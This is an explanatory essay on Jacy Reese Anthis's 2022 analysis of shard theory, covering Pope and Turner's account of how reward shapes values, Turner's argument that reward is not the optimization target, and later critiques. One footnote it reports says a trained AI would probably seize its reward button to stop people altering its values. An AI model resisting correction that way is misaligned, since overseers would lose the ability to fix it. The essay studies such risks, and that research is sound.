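# Jacy Reese Anthis on what kind of claim shard theory makes

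## What shard theory said in 2022

Shard theory is an account of how the rewards that people and AI systems receive during learning shape what they later pursue. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022, in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the informal debate about AI safety. That November, Jacy Reese Anthis wrote on LessWrong that he had read several of these posts and found the details interesting, but could not see the big picture. He took a theory to be a general claim that data could prove wrong, usually stated near the start of a scientific paper, and he could not find one.

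According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Anthis was then a doctoral student in sociology and statistics at the University of Chicago and had a first degree in neuroscience. He had co-founded the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University; AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

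### Alignment, reinforcement learning and reward

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate how this can go wrong with the story of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. The genie grants the wish as worded, so the king's food and daughter turn to gold too. Anyone who writes down a goal for a machine runs the same risk, because the machine can meet the goal as written without doing what the person meant.

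In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a numerical signal called the reward scores the result, and the training procedure strengthens the computations that led to the reward. The part that changes is often a policy network, a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each action. *Shard Theory*, an early overview by Udell (2022), explains that developers choose when reward arrives, either by writing a rule for it or by asking people to judge the system's behaviour. After the reward arrives and before the network changes, a step called credit assignment picks out which earlier computations to strengthen.

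Pope and Turner turned from machines to people because human development was the only process they knew of that reliably produces agents who care about things in the real world and, at least some of the time, about each other. It does this across different genes, cultures and life histories, and they thought that anyone who wanted to instil values in a machine should first find out how it works.

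### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's "The shard theory of human values" (September 2022) starts from three assumptions about neuroscience that they regarded as fairly mainstream.

1. Most circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, start out roughly random. Genes may settle the large-scale layout, but the fine wiring comes mostly from learning.
2. The brain learns by predicting its inputs. It guesses what it will sense or think next, compares the guess with what happens and corrects itself. The guess may concern a single cell's response to an edge, or whether a friend is about to come into view. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning.
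3. The brain does reinforcement learning. Circuits in the brainstem and midbrain, which genes do specify, release reward, and the thoughts that led to it become likelier to recur in similar circumstances. Pope and Turner took no position on the exact algorithm.

On this view, a person gets a world model from prediction and values from reward. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and what will follow from an action.

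Much of the argument rests on the first assumption. Turner had already described its main consequence in July, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022). Suppose engineers want an AI system to value trees. The trained network will probably contain some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which circuits will hold it or how they will encode it, so nobody can write a program in advance to read off how many trees the system believes there are. Turner argued that the same problem applies to genes and the brain. The concept of death forms at an unpredictable place in the cortex, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. By the same reasoning, he ruled out inborn detectors for thoughts about cheating on a partner, for sunk costs and for another person's higher status.

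Genes can, however, connect a circuit to nerve cells whose position they determine. Turner had no objection to the idea of an inborn detector for cute faces, wired to the cells that carry signals out of the retina. He also considered a possible objection to his own argument, that each concept might form in roughly the same place relative to other concepts, so an inborn circuit could look there. But people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person where sighted people usually have it would miss it in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was meant to explain. Turner thought it more likely that no such circuit exists.

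This is an argument from implausibility, and Turner estimated the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He raised it from 4% to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. A later reviewer on LessWrong objected that evolution had built much control circuitry before the cortex existed, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from that older circuitry. The reviewer argued that this would tie the cortex's concepts to inborn responses without genes having to locate those concepts. Turner granted that genes might have more access than he had supposed, but asked for evidence that it extended to abstract concepts.

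If Turner is right, genes can supply only crude rewards, triggered by things like tastes and simple visual patterns. Pope and Turner then had to show how something as specific as a human value could develop from those rewards.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Their worked example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They suppose that a single inborn circuit releases reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar.

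At first the baby has almost no world model. She happens to pick up a pouch within reach and sips from it, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After enough repetitions, she has a reflex that moves her arm towards a pouch when one appears in the middle of her visual field. The reflex doesn't help when the juice is behind her.

Meanwhile, by learning to predict, she has been building a rough model of the room, including the parts she cannot see. One day she turns round, sees the pouch and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward strengthens both the turn and the grab in situations where her model places juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on where she thinks the juice is, and longer sequences can grow in the same way, with each new step leading into one that already works.

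Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of influences a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those in which it led to reward before. A single component, such as the rule for grabbing a visible pouch, is a subshard. "Situation" here means the mental context, the signals that reach the relevant circuit from the rest of the brain, so two people in the same room may have different shards active. Pope and Turner also call any such contextual influence a "value." They admit that this is broad, since few people would list doughnuts among their values, and in such cases they prefer to say "doughnut shard."

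CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the post, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this process forms a friendship shard.

A child acquires many shards at once, and they can favour different actions. A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, and Pope and Turner expect learning to eliminate this switching. They describe how a brain settles on one plan as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that, according to the world model, end with the baby drinking juice, and it may lower the probability of others. The resulting plan reflects the bids of all the shards active at the time.

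Writers on shard theory differed in how literally they took the metaphor of bidding. Pope and Turner warned that shards are not little agents with their own world models, and guessed that most are "optimizers" only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A month earlier, Udell had described large shards as intelligent enough to negotiate and scheme against one another. He used this to explain why someone might turn down a top law school because it would feed an egotistical streak, which the person's other values want to prevent while they still have a veto. Both descriptions can be true if a few shards grow far more sophisticated than the rest, but they give a newcomer very different ideas of what a shard is.

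Pope and Turner applied their version to familiar habits. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet would not donate the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Pope and Turner explain that people get most of their rewards for helping children face to face, so the shards that favour helping are most active when the child is in view. They also discuss the shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Someone who simply weighed sweetness against health would decide whether to buy, and would have no reason to avoid the aisle. But if seeing sweets activates a shard, it makes sense for the shopper's other shards to favour a route where the sweets are out of sight.

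Pope and Turner acknowledged gaps in the theory. Someone who sends a drunken text and later feels embarrassed seems to undergo a kind of negative reward, though genes can hardly contain a detector for embarrassing texts. Pope and Turner wrote that they did not really understand how this works. They also set aside the values that people pick up by imitation or revise through moral reflection.

### Why reward need not become the goal

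The baby in the example develops a shard for juice rather than reward. Pope and Turner explain that credit assignment can strengthen only computations that took part in the action. The baby's computations were about the pouch, and none took the form "this will set off my sugar circuit", so credit assignment could not strengthen a computation of that kind. An adult who likes juice may later learn that a wire in the brain could stimulate the circuit directly, which is known as wireheading. The adult can foresee drinking less juice afterwards, so the juice shard counts against wireheading.

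Turner had made the general case in July, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He argued that reward will not, in general, be what a trained agent primarily values, and that it is better understood as a means of changing the network than as a statement of how good an outcome is. He was arguing against a standard textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximise a numerical reward signal, and against the many people who expected very capable trained systems to seek reward for its own sake.

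REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that the essay covers, shows what he meant. After the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, its weights θ change by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, R is the reward that followed and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction of change that would make the action likelier, and the reward determines how far the weights move along it. Reward thus appears in the rule that alters the network. It need not appear among the network's inputs, or anywhere in what the network computes.

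Turner's example is an AI system that a person rewards, by pressing a button, for putting rubbish in a bin. Even if the system later worked out what the button does, Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button for the sake of reward, because training had strengthened computations about rubbish and none about the button. In a footnote, however, Turner quotes Pope's remark that the system would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in a way it would not endorse.

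Turner argued that training can select for agents that collect a lot of reward without selecting for agents that want it. He said that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures whose aim is fitness, and that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that seeks reward, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks red things could all succeed in training.

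Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objected that their conditions fail outside small problems. An agent that had to try every action at least once would soon kill itself, and people do not cross the world to take a drug merely because it would be intensely rewarding. He accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expected intelligent agents to value it too, but as a weaker, secondary value. He also noted that he had not yet analysed language models trained with reinforcement learning after their initial training on text.

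Turner narrowed the essay twice after publication. On 15 November 2022, the day before Anthis's post appeared, he withdrew the statement that in policy gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He wrote that this was not true in general, and that reward instead makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy without learning a model of the environment. LessWrong's reference page, *Shard Theory*, still uses the older wording as shorthand, describing reward as reinforcing the circuits that led to it.

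### "Theory", "paradigm" and "frame"

The order of publication may have contributed to Anthis's trouble. "The shard theory of human values" is the sixth post in the collected series, *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). The earlier posts are about evidence from human beings, genes, evolution and reward, so someone reading in order meets several of the theory's consequences and supports before the theory itself. Other descriptions did not settle what kind of thing it was. Udell called it a research programme that was on priors "probably not going to pan out", and also said that it made predictions. AXRP called it a perspective.

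Pope and Turner knew that people were using the name "shard theory" loosely. People had been using it for months, based on drafts and comments, before any public document defined it, and an appendix to the September post tried to distinguish its meanings. The shard theory of human values is the account of how values form in the brain, and the post introduces it as a theory, without qualification. For the application to machines, Pope and Turner wrote "paradigm/theory/frame". This covers the study of how values will form in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and what properties those processes have.

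A theory, in Anthis's sense, consists of claims that could turn out false. A frame is a vocabulary and a set of questions, and need not predict anything by itself. A paradigm is broader, a shared way of doing research. The authors did not choose among these three terms for the AI case, and the September post mostly left AI alignment for later. They did object to also using "shard theory" for whatever lessons about alignment people drew from these ideas, which they preferred to call "insights from shard theory".

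## The four components and the objections to them

Anthis responded to the confusion by dividing shard theory into four components, in a scheme he worked out with help from Nathan Helm-Burger, another LessWrong user. Each component leads to the next:

1. The Shard Hunch is that human brains already manage something like alignment, so alignment researchers should study them.
2. The Shard Question asks how brains manage it, and how people could use the answer to align an AI system.
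3. The Shard Theory answers the part about brains with a set of claims, which Anthis labelled A, B, C and so on.
4. The Shard Insight answers the part about AI with a set of lessons, which he labelled X, Y, Z and so on.

The letters are placeholders, and Anthis wrote that he could now read shard theory posts as gradually filling them in. He did not say how to judge each component, but the four call for different tests. A hunch or a question is neither true nor false, so the test is whether the hunch is fruitful or the question well posed. The test for the Theory is whether its claims are true. An insight has to help someone build a safer system, and it can be true without doing that.

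### The Hunch

Anthis referred readers to two things Turner wrote in 2022 for the clearest statements of the Hunch. One is in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, where Turner recalled that Pope had approached him with what Pope claimed was a new alignment paradigm, which grew out of questions such as "why don't neuroscientists wirehead themselves?" Evolution cannot have bred an aversion to wireheading specifically, because our ancestors had no electrodes. If it bred a general aversion to tampering with one's own rewards, it is surprising that the aversion extends to a technology so unlike anything in the ancestral environment. Designers would like AI systems to generalise the way neuroscientists do, so they have a reason to find out how this happens.

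The other was a comment addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who had published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. One was that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world. Turner replied that the genome does it millions of times a day. He later argued that evolution found the human genome, the genome specifies a brain, the brain learns most of its values, and people reliably come to care about real things such as dogs. He concluded that some process between the genome and the adult must reliably produce such values, and that researchers can study it without rerunning evolution.

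This argument gives good reason to think the process exists, but engineers also need to be able to copy it. One commenter doubted that they could, because AI developers choose a network's design and let training find the weights, which seemed to put them in the position of evolution. Turner answered that genes do not set the brain's connections either but, like developers, specify a system that learns them.

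Another commenter objected that designers need to make a system care about something specific, whereas people have no designer to satisfy and their values "can be whatever". Turner disagreed because parents do not wonder whether their child will care about dogs or door hinges. The commenter accepted that people demonstrate one version of this feat, but not the version AI designers probably need.

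A critic made a similar point in an online discussion of the claim that only a failure of alignment has ever produced human values. The critic argued that if a gun has fired one bullet, we can expect it to be able to fire a second, but not that the second will hit the first. Nobody chose human values in advance as a target, so the fact that a process produced them once is no reason to expect it to do so again. The reply distinguished evolution from the reward system inside each person. It granted that evolution would usually fail to produce human values, but held that the relevant process is how a person's reward system leads to that person's values. This weakens the objection if people's reward systems keep producing similar values, as Turner's remark about parents suggests they do. But AI designers have to choose what an AI will value, and it is harder to choose what a child will value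 than to predict it.

Another possibility is that human learning works well only on the problems our ancestors faced. Pope addressed this in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He pointed out that researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, specifically for language. With almost no changes, it can also learn to recognise images, navigate game environments and process audio. He therefore doubted that we can infer much about how specialised a learning process is from the problems on which evolution selected it.

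Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, began his interview with Pope by asking why anyone should study how people form values, and called the idea a "research-methodological assumption". That describes the Hunch well, because it is about where researchers should look. Someone may need little confidence to act on such an assumption. Turner put the chance that Pope's line of thinking was "a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment" at about 5%. He thought this was enough to justify risking some of his reputation on it, though he expected to end up looking a little silly. No single experiment could refute a hunch held on those terms, but it would lose its appeal if years of work on the brain gave AI developers nothing they could not have found without it.

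### The Question

As Anthis words it, the Question is first "How does the human brain ensure alignment with its values" and then how to use that information to align an AI system with its designers' values. Anthis himself raised the difficulty with the second part that researchers had not agreed on a formal statement of the alignment problem. He suspected that, for any proposed solution, more than a tenth of the Alignment Forum's users would think it posed the problem in the wrong way.

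The first commenter to object found the decomposition useful but thought the Question took for granted that brains ensure alignment with their values. The commenter suggested that a brain might just aggregate data from its various shards and produce an illusion of values.

Anthis replied that whether the brain is aligned depends on what counts as a person's values. The brain's craving for sugar is a case of misalignment if those values are evolutionary ones such as reproduction, but the brain is arguably well aligned if the craving is itself one of the person's values. He also asked what would make the result an illusion. A brain that combines its shards and functions without constant insanity or paralysis seemed to him to meet the standard that many alignment researchers favour. He cited Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who had written that the field was still trying to work out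 how to point an advanced AI at anything at all. Anthis's example was filling a container with water. People can do it, but Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*, enchants a broom to do it and causes a flood.

The commenter answered that a person's values are independent at best and often contradictory, and that their apparent coherence is a rationalisation. For example, people with addictions take drugs they do not want to take. The consequences are usually milder, and the commenter admitted to writing on LessWrong instead of earning money. The commenter also linked to the fable of the swan, the pike and the crawfish, who try to pull a cart in three different directions.

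Anthis thought the dispute over begging the question was probably about wording, since a question has no conclusion and so cannot assume one. He agreed that values often conflict and that any rigorous theory of values would have to explain addiction. But he said that values also often favor the same choice, as when the wish for enjoyable experiences and the wish to satisfy hunger both lead to a tasty meal. He did not think alignment required satisfying every value completely, which is almost always impossible.

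His point about logic is correct, but it does not answer the objection. A question can presuppose something false, as "How does this perpetual-motion machine work?" does, and then nobody can answer it as asked. Anthis's better defence is that the presupposition is weak, since he assumes only that brains function tolerably well by their own standards. But this makes the part about AI less interesting, because the designers of a very capable system would want to know how to make it better aligned than a person with an addiction.

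Turner proposed instead replacing the word "values" with what it stands for. He asked how the genome, in a setting such as modern Western culture, reliably forms influences on decisions that lead people to do things like help their family and friends. This amounts to asking where friendship shards, which CHAI used to illustrate the theory, come from. Turner called the question relatively well-defined and said an answer is guaranteed to exist because people do form such influences.

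This wording meets the commenter's objection because it does not assume that a person's values fit together. Someone can have both a friendship shard and an addiction. The wording is also fair to shard theory's opponents. An opponent who thinks genes build in concern for relatives could give that as an answer. But Turner's version covers less than Anthis's. An explanation of where a friendship shard comes from need not explain why it outweighs a conflicting craving, and an AI designer would need to know both.

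### The Theory

Anthis offered the three assumptions about the brain as examples of A, B and C: that most cortical circuits start out roughly random, that the brain learns by prediction, and that it learns from reward. Each is true or false, and neuroscientists can look for evidence for or against it.

Turner gave a small example of such evidence in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He had read that dogs salivate at the sight of food by a hard-wired reflex, but doubted it because genes would then have to build a food detector into the dog's brain. After about eight minutes of searching, he found a passage from Pavlov's original lectures. A Dr Zitovich had taken several puppies from their mother and fed them only milk for a long time. When they were a few months old, he showed them bread or meat and measured no saliva.

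The result fits the view that dogs learn what food looks like, but it only weakly supports shard theory, because Turner accepts that genes can wire up responses to simple sensory signals. If the puppies had salivated, he could have attributed it to an inborn response to the smell of meat. Evidence about abstract concepts would be a harder test, because he thinks genes have no access to them.

The pseudonymous author ErisApprentice compared the theory more broadly with psychology and neuroscience in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024). The theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a signal or an action with what follows. But ErisApprentice found that the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, if a person's general beliefs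 affect what a reward teaches, a reward in one situation may change how the person acts in quite different ones. That would count against the theory's view that influences are tied to the situations in which they formed.

It would not count against A, B or C, because none of them mentions shards. Someone could accept that the cortex starts out random and learns from prediction and reward, and still think that it ends up with one consistent set of preferences. The distinctive claim, which gave shard theory its name, is that reward leaves behind many influences that are active in different situations. Anthis's list is open-ended, so this claim could be added as D, but his examples of what the Theory contains are all claims that Pope and Turner regarded as fairly mainstream.

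### The Insight

For X and Y, Anthis chose Turner's arguments that reward is not what a trained agent will mainly value and that genes cannot access learned concepts. The reward argument fits well because it is a warning to AI designers. In his reply to Anthis, Turner similarly described it as explaining a few general insights about alignment in deep learning. He wrote that it did not necessarily predict anything about modular, context-dependent influences inside a trained policy network.

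But the reward argument depends very little on the Theory. The update rule in REINFORCE is the same whatever the cortex is like at birth, so the argument from that rule would hold even if neuroscientists refuted all three assumptions. Only the examples from human life, such as people who do not cross the world to take a drug, rely on facts about people. Anthis presented the Insight as something the Theory would hopefully provide, but in this case Turner could have reached it without the Theory.

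The genome argument has the opposite problem. Its conclusion is about brains, and it relies heavily on the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random. If neuroscientists found an inborn circuit that detects thoughts of death, they would show that an important part of the argument is false. By that test, the argument belongs in the Theory with A, B and C.

Anthis's placement has some support, because Turner began the essay with an AI system that engineers want to value trees. A participant in another LessWrong discussion explained that the claim about brains also leads to a lesson for AI. Genes contain no circuit for a person's particular family, yet many people come to value their families from crude rewards. Researchers may therefore gain more from learning how crude rewards lead to values than from specifying rewards more exactly. That lesson is an Insight, and the claim about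 genes is one of its premises. It would be clearer to put the premise in the Theory and keep only the lesson as Y.

To find out whether an Insight is useful, someone has to use it to design a training process. Turner tried this on paper with a version of the well-known puzzle of how to build an AI system that makes diamonds, and Soares responded with four objections. Another LessWrong contributor thought that human values inside AI systems would look more like shards than like a utility function, which assigns a single score to every outcome. But a good description of a system's values does not by itself explain how to train them in, and the same contributor was unsure whether shard theory said much about how to give an AI system the values people want.

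### Whether "shard theory" covers AI

In a footnote, Anthis noted that Pope and Turner preferred the phrase "insights from shard theory" for lessons about alignment. He took this to mean that they did not count anything about AI alignment as part of shard theory. He expected this distinction to confuse people because alignment was so central to the project.

Turner replied that he had not meant to imply this. The September post also had a shard paradigm, theory or frame for AI, which he said definitely included insights about alignment. These insights were part of the shard theory of AI, but not of the shard theory of human values. Anthis then asked which of the two "shard theory" meant when nobody specified, and offered to correct his post if he had misread them.

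Turner answered that what "shard theory" referred to unfortunately depended on context. If he told colleagues he was working on shard theory that day, they would correctly infer that he meant AI. If he said that shard theory predicts that humans do something, he meant the theory of human values. "The shard theory posts" meant posts about both. He added that he still found his own explanation somewhat ambiguous.

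Other descriptions vary in the same way. Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In March 2023, Pope described it as covering both how human values form and how to guide a similar process in AI. Udell expected to test some of its predictions on AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, but also wrote that its failure to account for some facts about people "might well falsify the theory". Such a failure also counts against the predictions about AI if there is a single theory, but if there are two, the shard theory of AI could be right even though the shard theory of human values is wrong.

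Anthis's scheme has no obvious place for that second theory. His Theory is about brains and his Insight consists of lessons for designers, but the claim that trained networks develop several context-dependent goals is about AI systems themselves. Turner made a prediction of this kind, about an AI system in a maze, in the same comment thread. Such a claim is true or false in the same way as A, B and C, and it could be true even if brains work quite differently.

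## Whether shard theory is a theory or a language

Anthis's scheme includes theories, but he doubted that Pope and Turner had produced much of one yet. A theory, in his sense, can be as precise as Newton's laws of motion or as broad as Frankish's view that consciousness is an illusion, provided data could falsify it. He thought shard researchers were still mostly developing a language for stating such a theory later. He preferred Pope and Turner's terms "paradigm" and "frame" to their term "theory", but found both less specific than "language".

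Evidence could refute Anthis's examples A, B and C, but he also wanted the claims to be non-trivial. Nobody had made a claim about shards as definite as these examples.

### The comparison with causal inference

Anthis compared shard research to two developments in the study of cause and effect, Rubin's potential outcomes and Pearl's directed acyclic graphs. To see what these do, suppose doctors give a drug to 100 of 200 patients, mostly the severely ill.

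| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row and helpful in the other two. In Rubin's notation, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the drug's effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all patients. Doctors see only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so they need some way to estimate the other. In Pearl's notation, an analyst draws arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery and from the drug to recovery. If nothing else affects both treatment and recovery, the rules for such graphs give

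P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | drug, s) · P(s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

where s is severity and "do" means that someone gives the drug to everyone. The same sum without the drug gives 0.60, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

Patient data can't refute either notation, but they can show that a particular graph is wrong. A graph with no arrow from severity to the drug implies that mild and severe cases were equally likely to get the drug. That graph is wrong here, because the table shows that 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones took it.

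Shards had no comparable rules. LawrenceC, a LessWrong author who summarised the agenda in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* in December 2022, found neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for identifying shards in a given agent. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, later asked whether a shard was a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else. Two analysts with the same graph and table will both arrive at ten points, but they could disagree about whether a trained network contained one shard or five, and neither could show that the other had miscounted.

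Without a definition, the word "shard" can also apply to any agent. Someone could describe an agent that pursues a single goal everywhere as having one shard that is always active. A LessWrong commenter made the similar point that people can nearly always divide an agent's policy into fragments, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Pope and Turner could prevent this by defining a shard as active only in some contexts. But then the definition would include part of the hypothesis, whereas Pearl's arrows are equally useful to people whether or not they think the drug works. Anthis's comparison is therefore a better description of what shard research might become than of what it was in 2022.

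### Names and definitions

Anthis had come to think that the idea of a shard was less central to shard theory than the name suggested. Turner does not use the word in his essays on reward and the genome, and Anthis thought Pope and Turner could replace "shard" with "value" in the September post with very little loss of meaning.

Anthis is right about much of the post. It makes little difference whether a friend's smiles build up a friendship shard or a friendship value. Replacing "shard" with "value" works less well for the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle, because that explanation depends on an influence that the sight of sweets activates, which the ordinary word "value" does not suggest. It would also turn the post's proposal that human values are shards into a tautology. Anthis did say in a footnote that the post's definition of a value was unintuitively broad, and that making it precise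 would be an important part of building the theory.

Anthis also wondered whether "Brain-Inspired Alignment" would be a clearer label until a central concept emerged. The label describes the Shard Hunch well, but it would also cover rival approaches such as Steven Byrnes's, which is just as much inspired by the brain. LawrenceC contrasts shard theory with Byrnes's model of the brain, in which a large learning system starts from scratch and a much smaller, mostly hardwired system steers it.

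Anthis suspected that some of the debate about shard theory was about definitions. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had replied to Turner's essay on reward. Anthis thought the two were looking for the most useful meanings of "reward" and "optimization" and partly talking past each other. A later argument in the comments under LawrenceC's summary suggests that they also disagreed about facts. Christiano had written that we should expect an agent to maximise reward on the episodes that appear in training, because training selects for that. Turner answered that trained agents often fail to do so. He imagined a glitch that gives AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, a million points of reward for one exact sequence of 300 actions. The agent would almost certainly never try that sequence, and training can adjust an agent only in response to things it has tried.

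That looks like a disagreement about what agents do, but Christiano could reply that he meant the most reward among the things the agent had tried. He and Turner would then agree about the glitch and differ only over whether to call the agent's behaviour maximising. It is hard to tell which kind of disagreement this is until both sides say what they expect a particular agent to do.

Rubin and Pearl also had a clear question to answer, such as how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug, while alignment researchers had no agreed formulation of theirs. Anthis thought it less controversial to define success after AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's) arrives, for example as a threshold for how much value persists. But such a definition gives researchers less guidance beforehand, and it is still disputed. Some people want to keep human values as close as possible to their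 current path, while others think that aim is confused.

Turner replied to Anthis that he and Pope had chosen "shard" carefully, but that calling the present version "shard theory" may have been a mistake, partly for the reasons Anthis gave. He said they were not yet making precise predictions, but thought they could make informal ones, such as that agents will generalise competently in more than one way, depending on the context. For example, an agent trained on mazes with a red exit somewhere on the right might go right when it sees nothing red, and go towards red things when it sees them. This prediction is the kind of claim Anthis was looking for, because it would be false if the agent pursued one fixed goal in every situation.

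A harsher critic later wrote that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and that it mostly restated a common assumption among machine learning researchers, that a network is just a set of heuristics. Turner had always taken that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas he saw shard theory as being about how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence. Another commenter objected that the theory left out this gradual process. It began with simple rules, such as going to a nearby diamond, and ended with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little about how one becomes the other. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had decided to get experimental results instead.

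### Two lists of claims

Two other people tried to say what shard theory claimed. LawrenceC cited Anthis's post as similar in motivation, but listed the claims themselves where Anthis had used letters:

1. Agents are well modelled as being made of shards.
2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's world model, rather than raw sensations.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
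4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimises for.
5. Agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in all contexts, will take control from the others.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path of its training and relatively little on its architecture.
7. Designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying when it gets reward.
8. Goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is not a problem for alignment.
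9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.

LawrenceC, who was not on Turner and Pope's team, warned that his summary probably misrepresented their beliefs in places. Nate Soares still offered him a $3,000 prize for it.

The list lets readers bring evidence against one claim at a time. On the sixth, LawrenceC mentioned small networks trained to do modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. A one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler type of network with about as many parameters used up to fifty, so architecture made a large difference to what they learned. These networks have no values in any ordinary sense, so this is weak evidence about the sixth thesis, and it doesn't bear on the first five.

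The list also shows how some claims depend on others. The eighth sounds reckless by itself, and its defence depends on the seventh. The argument is that designers who understand well enough how rewards produce values can choose rewards whose flaws cancel out the flaws in how the agent generalises. The ninth could be false even if the others are true, although LawrenceC thought this would badly damage shard theory's credibility.

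Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, went further in separating the parts. He and others had been asking whether they agreed with shard theory, but he came to think that the question was confused and that shard theory was a collection of related claims people should judge one by one. He listed six claims that do not need the word "shard" and four that do, writing his list before reading LawrenceC's so that it would be independent. He agreed with two of the ten claims, tentatively agreed with two more and took no position on the rest.

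Lang's main objection was to the basic idea that shards are sets of context-dependent computations that were useful in getting reward in the past. He agreed that reinforcement learning produces such things, but could not find a non-obvious prediction in the idea. Suppose an agent does something useless just before it does something that earns reward. Training will probably strengthen the useless action too, but it is not part of a shard because it was not useful. An agent therefore contains both shards and other computations, and naming one group does not predict anything. "Definitions do not constitute theorems," Lang wrote, and he cited Turner's concession about the name. He made an exception for people, because nobody knows for certain that they learn in roughly this way, so the idea could be false when applied to them.

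Lang's next claim is more definite. Each active shard gives every possible action a score, the agent adds up the scores, and the totals determine the probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(Σₖ zₖ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Σₖ zₖ(s, b))

Here zₖ(s, a) is the score that shard k gives action a in situation s, and the sum over b covers all available actions. LawrenceC used a different rule for a toy example in a footnote. Under that rule, each shard has a single strength, and the agent acts on one shard at a time, choosing stronger shards more often.

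The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a child can go to some juice, to a friend, or to a bench between them. Her juice shard gives these options scores of 2, 0 and 1.5, and her friendship shard gives them 0, 2 and 1.5. Under Lang's rule the totals are 2, 2 and 3, so she goes to the bench about 58% of the time. Under LawrenceC's rule, if the shards are equally strong and each recommends its highest-scoring option, she goes to the juice half the time, to the friend half the time and never to the bench. Both rules are reasonable readings of "bidding". As LawrenceC noted, shard theory did not specify how an agent combines the bids into an action.

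### One claim in three schemes

The three schemes differ in how they treat Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target. Anthis's label, Insight X, shows what the argument is for. But the label covers a whole essay, so a reader who doubts X cannot tell which part to dispute.

LawrenceC's fourth thesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which he considered relatively uncontroversial, is that a trained agent need not end up pursuing its reward. The strong version is that the agent's goals will usually differ so much from reward that it is a mistake to think of it as maximising reward at all. LawrenceC rejected the strong version for sophisticated systems. He expected training on more kinds of task to favour agents that aim directly at reward, because fewer other features of the world then coincide perfectly with it. He liked alignment researcher Rohin Shah's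 comparison, in which treating reward as the goal is like Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that works in most situations, and Turner's view is like general relativity.

Once the two versions were separate, people could say how likely they found each one. In the comments, Turner gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents mainly base their decisions on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The second number is probably higher than readers would expect from the title of his essay alone.

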